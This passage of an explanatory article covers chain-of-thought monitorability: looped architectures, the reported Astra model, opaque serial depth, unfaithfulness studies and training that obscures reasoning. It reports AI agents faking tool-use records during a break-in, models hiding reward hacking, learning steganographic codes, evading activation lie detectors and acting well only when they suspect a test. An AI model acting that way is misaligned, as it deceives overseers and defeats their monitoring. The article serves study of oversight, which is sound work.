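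These are upper limits, and a model may use only a small part of such a list. Ordinary transformers also pass large amounts of unreadable information up through their layers, but their only path from the top layer back to the bottom carries words, at about 17 bits per step. Coconut increases that path's capacity ten-thousandfold and no longer uses words to carry the information.

### Counting the hidden steps

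Looping some of a model's layers adds a fixed amount of hidden computation per token, but in Coconut the hidden computation grows for as long as the model keeps reasoning in continuous thoughts. Suppose a model has 100 layers and runs 60 of them twice, so each token takes 40 + 2 × 60 = 160 layers of computation instead of 100. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest chain of dependent steps is 160,000 layers, but it passes through a readable token at least once every 160 layers. If the same model instead produces 1,000 continuous thoughts without looping, as in Coconut, the chain is 100,000 layers long and contains nothing readable. With 10,000 thoughts, it would be a million layers long.

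A cap on passes per token limits the length of a looped model's hidden reasoning only if information can't pass from late passes back to early ones. Looped models must store activations used to process later tokens, and one way to save memory is to share that storage between passes. In some versions of this, an early pass on one token can read what a late pass on a previous token stored. The chain of hidden steps can then continue from token to token beyond the cap, and the words in between might carry none of the reasoning.

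Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), of Google DeepMind, turned this kind of counting into a formal measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through an interpretable step. Counting layers gives a rough idea of it, but people disagree about what makes a layer, so the paper breaks the computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers, such as additions or multiplications. Operations that can happen at the same time add no depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, since a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. A network's depth is the number of rounds in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that gives the same results.

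Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so the researchers calculate upper bounds. For the version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, the bound is 4,490 operations at the longest input it accepts, and for the 27-billion-parameter version it is 11,662. Depth therefore grew about 2.6 times while size grew 27 times. The more revealing result is how depth grows in each design. For a model with *L* layers that work on lists of *D* numbers, a text of *T* tokens gives an ordinary transformer a depth that grows in proportion to

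$$L(\log T + \log D).$$

If the model replaces its written reasoning with $T_{\text{cot}}$ latent steps, the depth grows as

$$L \, T_{\text{cot}} (\log T + \log D).$$

The number of reasoning steps now multiplies all the other factors. A memory that stores activations and persists between queries is worse still, because each stored item can build on earlier ones indefinitely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound for this case in terms of layers, width and text length.

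All of this depends on a judgement about which steps count as interpretable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), the paper version of Redwood Research's measure, proposes a standard. A step counts as a break in the hidden computation if it produces tokens whose meanings the model learned from human material in pretraining, and if nobody has rebuilt the model to use those tokens as code for something else. Continuous thoughts and invented tokens that never had a human meaning fail this standard.

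The rule is deliberately permissive. A chain of thought that reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish still counts as readable, because the measure is supposed to depend only on the design and the training plan, so that a company can calculate it before spending anything on training. But a low score means only that the model's reasoning has to pass through tokens that once meant something, not that anyone can understand it. Redwood therefore wants companies to report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

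For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate depth as the number of layers multiplied by

$$4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With lists of 10,000 numbers and a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 56 + 17 + 17 = 90 per layer. The invented model then compares as follows.

| Design | Layers between readable tokens | Approximate depth |
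|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, each run once | 100 | 9,000 |
| 60 of the 100 layers run twice | 160 | 14,400 |
| 60 of the 100 layers run 20 times | 1,240 | 111,600 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts through 100 layers | 100,000 | 9,000,000 |

Redwood found no open model with a written chain of thought deeper than 17,000 on this scale, and depth among open models has grown slowly for years. Running 60 layers twice would keep the invented model within that range. Running them 20 times would take it far outside. (Redwood and Google DeepMind count elementary operations differently, so Gemma's 11,662 doesn't belong on this scale.)

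The measure has some limitations. Sheffield and colleagues find that it closely follows the number of layers in open models, with some exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Redwood attributes that model's high score to a flaw in the definition, because the extra depth comes from long sequences of very small calculations. The measure also reflects how much hidden reasoning a design allows, not how much a trained model does. Huginn, for example, is many layers deep but doesn't seem to reason very well in them.

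### What is known about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique which improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, posted on the forum LessWrong the next day, said the article likened the technique to Huginn's and reported that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

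Some of the coverage that followed was misleading. Looping adds sequential steps, but Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as writing that the technique lets Astra "operate outside of the sequential thinking" typical of reasoning models. Astra still writes a chain of thought, although Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, told readers of Fortune that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. As Raschka points out, reusing layers doesn't suppress written reasoning. It adds computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would, and the model may then need fewer written steps.

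OpenAI has confirmed less than the press reported. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn also reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, effectively acknowledging that Astra uses some. OpenAI's system card for Astra, which Understanding AI quotes, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Looping may not have caused that decrease. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear, but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

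In his statement, Pachocki didn't specify which layers Astra repeats, how many times, or whether it could run more passes than it does now. He also didn't specify whether "depth" refers to one token or to a whole answer, which would matter if Astra shared memory between passes. Outsiders can't calculate Astra's depth limit from the factor of two, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, the limit would be 240. The LessWrong post's guess that Astra makes three or four passes assumes it has fewer distinct layers than GPT-4 had.

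### Why critics expect the loops to multiply

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, said that the first report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). After OpenAI later gave a figure for Astra's depth, Greenblatt welcomed the openness but argued that the figure was compatible with Astra having a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up.

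He asked whether OpenAI could easily improve Astra's performance by running it much deeper, perhaps after a little extra training. He also asked whether the model was already unusually good at reasoning without text, and whether its design made it natural to increase depth in the next training run. He said he would be much less concerned if extra passes brought little benefit. His main fear is that developers will scale the approach until all or nearly all of a model's reasoning is hidden, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish article that relays TechCrunch's reporting. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, warned in the same report that OpenAI could increase the looping enough to destroy monitorability altogether.

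This argument is about incentives, and much of it holds even if Astra is easy enough to monitor. Looping saves money because, as Understanding AI explains, 100 layers run twice might reason nearly as well as 200 separate layers while using less memory. Kahn adds that unreadable reasoning is harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on it.

Looping also changes who pays for depth, and when. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary transformer has to bear the cost throughout pretraining and can't add layers afterwards. A looped model can do most of its training with few passes and use many later. Huginn's trainers rarely gave it as many as 64 passes, yet it could use 64 effectively once trained, according to the LessWrong post. Its author therefore thinks a looped model with a depth of 10,000 operations much likelier than an ordinary transformer that deep, while seeing no reason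 to worry more about looping if the depth is the same. (The post counts operations more coarsely than Redwood does.)

Competition could then push the number up even if OpenAI held back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project and is one of the authors of the *AI 2027* scenario, answered Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. He called for an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Mynet's article passes on a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique too. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026, two of them lead authors of the 2025 position paper, wrote in a joint letter that companies relying on monitorability shouldn't go ahead with developments that reduce it further. (OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which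 they dispute.)

Developers also have practical reasons to stop at a few passes. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each pass makes the user wait longer for every token and, in standard implementations, takes more memory because its activations are stored separately. Published models seem to reflect this. Huginn averaged 32 passes during training in 2025, but Ouro, from later the same year, used four, and Loopie, a much larger model from July 2026, used two. These figures come from a survey in the LessWrong post, which an AI model compiled and the post's author mostly hadn't checked. They suggest that a few passes are the best trade-off at present. The escalation argument depends heavily on whether that holds for models of frontier size, and the post's author knew of no direct test.

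The case also depends on how much hidden reasoning is dangerous. The researcher Fabien Roger has suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. He puts one run through GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so a model could make about 250 such passes per token and stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks limits this loose are worthless. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a bound on depth rules out much only when it is very low. He does not think a model is safe merely because it writes a token of English every few hundred layers.

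Some researchers also lowered their estimates after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The agents had falsified the record of their actions by faking tool use. Greenblatt argued that agents capable of extensive latent reasoning could have built a much more elaborate false account without the planning showing in their text. The lesson drawn in the LessWrong post is that a model would only have to work out silently how to hide its later thinking, not plan an entire escape that way. The author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough for that but that ten or twenty times might be. No experiment supports those numbers, but they illustrate why going from two passes to twenty could matter even though the model would still have a chain of thought.

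### The scenario in *AI 2027*

Many of those alarmed by Astra had met the idea in *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. In the branch where things go badly, the AIs switch from reasoning in English to "neuralese". Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes them sending each other messages in neuralese as lists of numbers. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter and co-wrote the scenario, says he and his co-authors treated neuralese as a prelude to AIs that could escape human monitoring, and that some readers accused them of scaremongering about something hypothetical.

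In September 2026 people began to use the word "neuralese" for Astra's loops as well. Both designs let the model work on activations that people can't read, but they differ in how long it can do so. Astral Codex Ten describes the scenario's version as a model that finishes its 100 layers and sends the resulting thought back to the first layer instead of writing text, which is essentially Coconut on a large scale. Astra, as reported, repeats some layers and then has to produce a token. Alexander gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. It does eight layers of processing and is no worse for oversight than an ordinary eight-layer model, which developers could always have built.

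So the fears about Astra and the scenario in *AI 2027* involve different steps. More passes per token would make the chain of thought sparser, with more reasoning between one word and the next. Dropping the chain would require a model that can think at length in activations, and Alexander argues that developers can't yet train one. Models learn to reason in words from human writing, and there is no comparable collection of reasoning in activations to train on. Within a fixed compute budget, extra passes also leave less computation for extra words, so a developer would look for the best balance between them rather than loop for as long as possible.

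Coconut was also slow to train because each continuous thought depends on the one before, so the computer has to produce them one at a time. An ordinary transformer can train on every word of a text at once. The difference makes it slow and expensive to pretrain a model like Coconut on enormous amounts of text, but it matters less as developers shift spending towards reinforcement learning, in which models already generate their reasoning one step at a time. The LessWrong post's author argued in 2025 that this shift would make recurrent designs more practical, and wonders whether it explains why looping has reached a frontier model now. Researchers are still trying to remove the bottleneck of text completely. Redwood Research lists scaled-up versions of a 2026 proposal, the full-bandwidth transformer, among the designs that concern it most. This design can carry an unreadable state forward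 through an entire context window (all the text a model can take into account at once).

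## The case that the risk is overstated

Before OpenAI commented on Astra's design, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote that if the first report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that the technique was "potentially reckless". A few hours after the report, Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His statement persuaded some alarmed observers that they had overreacted.

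### How much a factor of two matters

Astral Codex Ten explains the reasoning behind Pachocki's reply. Developers have been adding layers for years. GPT-2 had 48 and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody treated the increase as a threat to oversight. Suppose GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra gets the equivalent of 180 by repeating some of them. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of computation, GPT-4 would have to put its reasoning into text at least eight times, and Astra at least five. Astra would leave less text to monitor than GPT-4, but no less than an ordinary 180-layer model would.

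Several people outside OpenAI made similar arguments. Raschka called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" and compared two of OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet hardly anyone worries that Sol is much less interpretable. Raschka thinks a more capable model writes less mainly because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

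The comparison with Luna and Sol is a good argument that any loss of monitorability isn't specific to looping, but it does little to show that monitorability hasn't fallen. Raschka acknowledges that OpenAI's system card for Astra reports reduced monitorability, mostly associated with shorter and less informative reasoning. Shorter reasoning gives a monitor less to work with, whatever the cause.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, collects other reactions. A researcher who posts as xuan thought people were "updating way too negatively", because looping lets a model do somewhat more computation between tokens without removing the chain of thought. xuan promised to reconsider if Astra did about 100 ordinary passes' worth of computation per token, which is far above Pachocki's figure. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true,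 called the clarification "great news" because the increase in opaque serial depth seemed minor. He still wanted companies to go no further until they had much better tools for alignment and interpretability.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has joined OpenAI, described the episode as a panic over a false claim. He mostly objected that people had to settle the matter by arguing on social media with almost no facts. He wants independent experts to examine AI companies' architectural decisions and report to the government and the public, as auditors do with company accounts. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, feared that the false claim could do damage if competitors gave up on readable reasoning because they thought OpenAI already had.

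Some researchers suspect that looping could make a model's internal work easier to read. If a developer trains a model to give usable output after any number of passes, a monitor can check which token the model would have produced after each one. One commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* tried this with the open model Ouro. For more than 95% of tokens, the output was the same after every pass, so a monitor could concentrate on the rest. But a monitor can't tell from a changed token why the model changed it, and many of the changes were only in phrasing. Another commenter, who had done similar work on Huginn, still considered these readouts much worse for monitoring than a chain of thought. It isn't known whether OpenAI trained Astra in a way that allows such readouts.

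Pachocki's figure is fairly good evidence about Astra today, though it comes from the developer and outsiders haven't been able to check it. It makes it unlikely that Astra does most of its reasoning between words. It doesn't establish that a doubling is harmless. The author of the LessWrong post cites a study, on which the author worked, of how long a task models can do without a chain of thought, measured by how long it takes a person. In that study, multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 was enough to double the length. If that relationship held all the way, doubling the layers would multiply the length by

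$$2^{\log 2 / \log 1.3} \approx 6.$$

The author isn't very confident in the 1.3 and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Astral Codex Ten got a similar answer by asking an AI model for rough estimates. The model estimated that doubling depth with loops would gain 0.03 of a GPT generation, compared with about 0.25 for doubling the number of real layers. This is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a repeated layer adds processing but no new room for knowledge. A factor of two could therefore make anything from a negligible to a substantial difference, and only tests of the model itself can show which.

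The figure also covers only OpenAI's "present" models. Greenblatt worries about a dial that OpenAI could turn up in its next models, and Pachocki's statement doesn't rule that out. Published looped models provide better evidence against rapid escalation. According to Raschka, the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, found that more passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. But the model is small, and the economics may be different at the frontier.

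### What Pachocki is worried about

Pachocki disputes the alarm about Astra's architecture but not the alarm about monitorability. In the same statement, he called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture. He set out those reasons a few days later in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

He describes monitoring the chain of thought as OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment training works. This depends on leaving the reasoning itself unsupervised. He claims only that it can let OpenAI monitor the extra ability that models gain by reasoning, not that it will expose misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users partly to stop competitors from copying it, but he says the main reason was to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good.

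OpenAI's evaluations now indicate that its ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". One reason is that agents increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to separate the text they train from the text they leave alone. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

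Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 position paper who was investigating the cause at OpenAI, believed Astra's drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence and not from architecture or direct pressure. If he is right, there is less reason for alarm about looping but more reason for alarm in general. A company can decide not to loop its layers, but it can't easily make its models more capable without making them better at thinking silently, if the two really go together. For that reason, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* calls a jump in intelligence the worst possible explanation. The paper doubts that it is the whole explanation, because monitorability fell further with Astra than earlier trends would suggest, and says that looping or some unnoticed training pressure may have contributed.

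Pachocki is hopeful that OpenAI can strengthen monitorability, for instance by combining it with monitors that read activations. But he also writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. So he does not claim that readable reasoning is safe, and he disagrees with Greenblatt mainly over how much of the danger comes from loops.

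### Whether there was much to lose

A more radical objection is that written reasoning was never a reliable account of what a model does, so developers lose little if it becomes less informative. In *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues challenge the assumption that a chain of thought explains a model's answer. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable. The share was 38% in medical AI and 63% in work on autonomous systems, where a false explanation could do harm. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Astra went further, suggesting that people might judge the risks of AI more accurately without written reasoning to lean on.

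In the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reasoning questions that contained a nudge towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A), and in another, the user suggested an answer. The nudges reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task, but the models almost never mentioned them and instead gave other reasons for the nudged answer. The LessWrong essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this refutes the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

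In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead altered a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one example, the written steps did determine the answer. The question says that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, then asks what share of the whole population has at least four. The model's reasoning correctly gave 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% partway through the reasoning, the model continued from the error and calculated 6%. Since 6% wasn't one of the options, it chose 4.67%.

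Lanham and colleagues found that a model's answers often didn't depend on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. On three sets of school science questions, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the model mostly didn't rely on the text. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The model scored 96% on the easiest science questions with or without reasoning, but on AQuA its score rose from 28% to 43% when it could write. The researchers suggest that the model may have relied more on the text where it was less able to do without it. One set of logic questions didn't fit this pattern, because the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved the score.

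Two of their other tests checked for reasoning that didn't appear in the text. Replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots gave the model the same extra computation but didn't improve its accuracy. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to performance, so the phrasing didn't seem to carry hidden information. On most tasks, though, the written reasoning of larger models was less faithful than that of smaller ones. The models wrote about four sentences per question and had no reinforcement learning on long reasoning, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

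Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models in the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added small hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is (A), according to *Unreliable narrators*, an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a deliberate flaw in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaw on nearly every question, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

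These results are evidence against treating the chain of thought as a complete explanation. Whether they also weaken the case for monitoring depends on what kind of hint the model was hiding. A model can follow a professor's opinion without working anything out, so it has no need to write about it. For its August 2025 reply to this research, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), if a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using it. Monitors were also more reliable at detecting complex reasoning than simple reasoning.

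The two sets of findings are compatible because Anthropic tested models that could succeed without writing out their reasoning, while METR tested cases where they needed to write it out. Yoshua Bengio is an author of both *CoT Is Not Explainability* and the 2025 position paper in favour of monitoring. The two papers are consistent because a monitor doesn't need a full explanation of the model's reasoning.

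So investigators could lose a useful source of evidence if models' reasoning became harder to read. In Baker's experiment, the monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning. Wildeford pointed out to Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what OpenAI's agents had done in the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt, who took part in one of the investigations, said that his team relied on them heavily. But METR's finding also shows that the value of reading the reasoning depends on models needing to write it out to use hard clues. If models learn to use harder and harder clues without writing, more of the cases that matter will look like Anthropic's experiment.

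### Shaping the reasoning on purpose

Developers who follow the advice to leave the chain of thought alone give up a possible way to make models behave better. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in December 2024, is the best-known attempt to use it. The method is meant to teach a model to recall the relevant safety rules in its reasoning and apply them before it answers. First, an existing model that is given the rules writes examples, and a second model selects the good ones. The new model then learns to imitate those examples without seeing the rules, so it has to remember them. Reinforcement learning follows, but the model that scores the answers doesn't see the chain of thought.

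Deliberative alignment trains the reasoning by imitation, and OpenAI left the reasoning out of the scoring specifically to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning. This avoids the arrangement in Baker's experiment, where the model could raise its reward by not stating its intentions. One can therefore accept the lesson of that experiment and still think that some training on reasoning is good for safety.

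In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a test of the method. They trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or withholding relevant information. Across a wide range of situations that the training hadn't covered, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Reductions that large would be hard to give up just to avoid shaping the chain of thought through training.

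The trained models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened that belief and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they thought they were being tested, but the researchers couldn't say how much. They knew about the problem only because they could read the reasoning. Critics respond that a developer who improves a model's behaviour by shaping its reasoning still needs reasoning that training hasn't shaped to check whether the improvement is real.

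Pachocki, whose company developed the method, is cautious about alignment training in general. He says that rewarding behaviour for being consistent with written principles works very well on average but can be brittle in situations that training didn't cover. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. He is also wary of relying on a model's general habit of thinking in an aligned way, because if training then pushes the model hard enough towards difficult goals, it can learn motivated reasoning, adjusting its good-sounding thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. Such reasoning may be harder for a monitor to deal with than an absence of visible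 reasoning, because it looks conscientious.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and is another author of the position paper, has defended the more controversial idea of training on what happens inside a model instead of on what it writes. For example, researchers could build a classifier that detects lying from a model's activations, then use its output as a training signal. In a 2026 post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argued that this might be very useful for safety, and that it would be a mistake not to do the research to find out. He didn't claim that companies should already be using it on frontier models.

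Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls training on the signals that developers use to check a model "the most forbidden technique". The objection from Baker's experiment also applies to training on a model's activations. Training can satisfy the classifier by making the model honest, or by changing the activations so that the classifier no longer recognises a lie. The second outcome would be especially harmful, because developers hope to rely on activations if the text becomes uninformative. Researchers could keep some classifiers out of training and use them only as checks, but a model that has learned to evade one might evade similar ones too.

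In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI used a lie detector that reads a model's activations to help label training data. Some models became honest and others learned to evade the detector, depending on the training method, how many lies the detector caught, and how tightly training held the model to its original behaviour. This supports Nanda's case for research, since these details affected the result. It also supports the critics' case against trying the idea on a frontier model before anyone can tell the two outcomes apart.

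### Hard tasks and other safeguards

The remaining argument is that although models can hide simple misdeeds, the most dangerous ones are not simple. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) says that transformers have to write out their reasoning for difficult tasks, and that models struggle to suppress information even when told to. A model plotting something serious would then have to plan in text, where a monitor could read it. Even if it wrote nothing suspicious, it would still have to act, and other safeguards would monitor its actions. Korbak and colleagues recommended monitoring the chain of thought only alongside existing safety methods. When OpenAI released Astra, Korbak noted that the company's deployed monitors see actions as well as reasoning and still work reliably.

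*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* responds that a model that needs to write could still keep its purpose out of the text. It compares the model to someone plotting a revolution, who benefits from a notebook even if the secret police will read it, because they can write down train times and the price of eggs and keep the purpose in their head. Korbak said that the day a leading laboratory trains a frontier model with unmonitorable reasoning would be among the darkest in the current era of AI, and that Astra's release was not that day. But he was still deeply worried about the trend, and he described monitoring the chain of thought as a core part of OpenAI's safety strategy with no good substitute.

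## Does ordinary training make reasoning less revealing?

Baker and colleagues made a model's reasoning uninformative with a penalty that OpenAI now advises developers to avoid. Most training affects reasoning less directly. Developers reward correct answers, discourage long-winded reasoning and teach models to give polite, harmless replies, usually without meaning to change what the reasoning reveals. Researchers disagree about whether such training changes it anyway, and their 2025 experiments seem at first to conflict.

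### Experiments that seem to disagree

Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Pressure*, trained a reasoning model under several different incentives. They measured monitorability by whether a monitor could use the model's reasoning to predict a key hidden variable in the task. Two of the incentives are common in ordinary training: a penalty on long reasoning, and a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. Neither had a consistent effect on monitorability once the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. (Without that allowance, a model that simply got worse at the task could look as if it were hiding something.)

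The researchers also found that rewarding the model when the monitor guessed wrong reduced monitorability, but rewarding the model when the monitor guessed right didn't reliably increase it. The final training stage that Bakker and Anwar tested in 2026 did increase monitorability, but their models' reasoning had already become less informative before this stage, so there was more to recover.

In *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought under Process Supervision*, Joey Skaf and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that they needed written reasoning to solve, and lowered the reward whenever certain strings appeared in that reasoning. The models wrote other strings instead and kept solving the tasks by the same method. When the penalised strings all belonged to one class, the models learned a general code from a few examples, and also replaced members of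 the class that they had never seen in training. A monitor that searches for particular words would miss such reasoning, but one that reads the whole text might still work out the meaning from context.

In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Jacob Drori and colleagues (2025) trained models against a monitor that had access only to outputs, which is roughly what OpenAI had recommended after Baker's experiment. The reasoning still became less informative, and the paper describes two ways this can happen. One is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, so a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too.

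The other would exist even if the model kept its thinking and answering styles perfectly separate. Reinforcement learning gives one reward to a whole attempt. If $c$ is the chain of thought, $y$ is the answer and $R(y)$ is a reward that depends only on the answer, a basic form of the algorithm adjusts the model's weights in the direction

$$R(y)\,\big[\nabla \log p(c) + \nabla \log p(y \mid c)\big].$$

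The first term in the brackets makes the reasoning more likely, and the second makes the answer more likely given that reasoning. The reward multiplies both, so training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to come before a high-scoring answer, even though the score depends only on the answer.

Suppose a developer subtracts 1 from the reward whenever an answer reveals that the model used a leaked hint. The model's answers reveal this 60% of the time when its reasoning discusses the hint, but only 10% of the time when its reasoning doesn't mention it. The average penalty is therefore 0.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so the model learns to leave the hint out of its reasoning as well as its answers.

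Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem. Using separate models to think and to answer removes the shared weights, and applying the penalty only to the answer's tokens removes it from the first term above. The remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training. Output training therefore doesn't have to make reasoning harder to monitor, but hiding the reasoning from the scorer isn't enough to prevent this.

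### Sorting rewards before training

Kaufmann and colleagues proposed the idea of conflicting rewards in 2026, and it explains some of the disagreement. In their view, a reward on the reasoning acts on the words the model writes, while a reward on the output acts on the computation the model must do to succeed, so a developer can compare the two before training begins. Rewards that don't conflict may be orthogonal, like a reward for capital letters, or aligned, meaning that writing high-scoring reasoning makes the model do computation that improves its output. For example, rewarding logically sound steps in a proof could align the two.

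The prediction that only conflict would reduce monitorability held on both the code task and the coin-flip task. The researchers tested it with ordinary reinforcement learning and with an in-context version, in which a model adapts to feedback in its prompt without changing its weights.

The coin task helps explain why length penalties have had mixed results. To follow a long series of flips, the model has to keep a record as it goes, and its reasoning has little padding to remove. Under a length penalty, it began to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. On a task where the reasoning has more padding, a model could satisfy the same penalty by repeating itself less. If length penalties conflict with only some tasks, we would expect MacDermott's finding of no consistent effect.

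The account fits the other experiments less well. It assumes that an output reward affects only computation, but Drori's models changed the words in their reasoning in response to one. A developer could fix the account by counting this spillover as a hidden reward on the reasoning, but that makes the sorting much harder to do in advance because nobody writes the hidden reward down. The experiments on BigMath and Lean4 pose a similar problem, since those models began to hide their hacking when they received only a task reward.

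Skaf's word ban is a borderline case. If a plain synonym is available, an honest text could satisfy both rewards, so Kaufmann and colleagues' account would predict no harm. The models invented a code anyway. Training may not find an honest solution even when one exists and the models start out inclined to reason openly. The account is also mostly limited to cases where the important computation happens in the text. It is a useful check for a developer about to add a reward, but it can't certify a whole training run.

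### Two large training runs at OpenAI

Small experiments can exaggerate a danger by applying more pressure than a company would, or understate it by using far less training. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 study by OpenAI, tested frontier models with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. These covered bias, flattery of the user and cheating, along with ordinary tasks where nothing goes wrong.

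In two frontier training runs that OpenAI researchers tracked, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. They had suspected that length limits, indirect pressure and drift might reduce it during reinforcement learning, even when nobody scores the reasoning.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* likewise argues that reinforcement learning on checkable problems can spontaneously improve monitorability. It also cites earlier work in which the abilities models gained from such training carried over unevenly to other kinds of task, so an improvement on mathematics problems may not extend to an agent managing someone's files.

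OpenAI cautions that it has only two runs as evidence and that much more reinforcement learning could reverse the result. A steady average can also hide low scores on particular tests. The models were generally very monitorable, but they scored very low on Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about flattery is visible.

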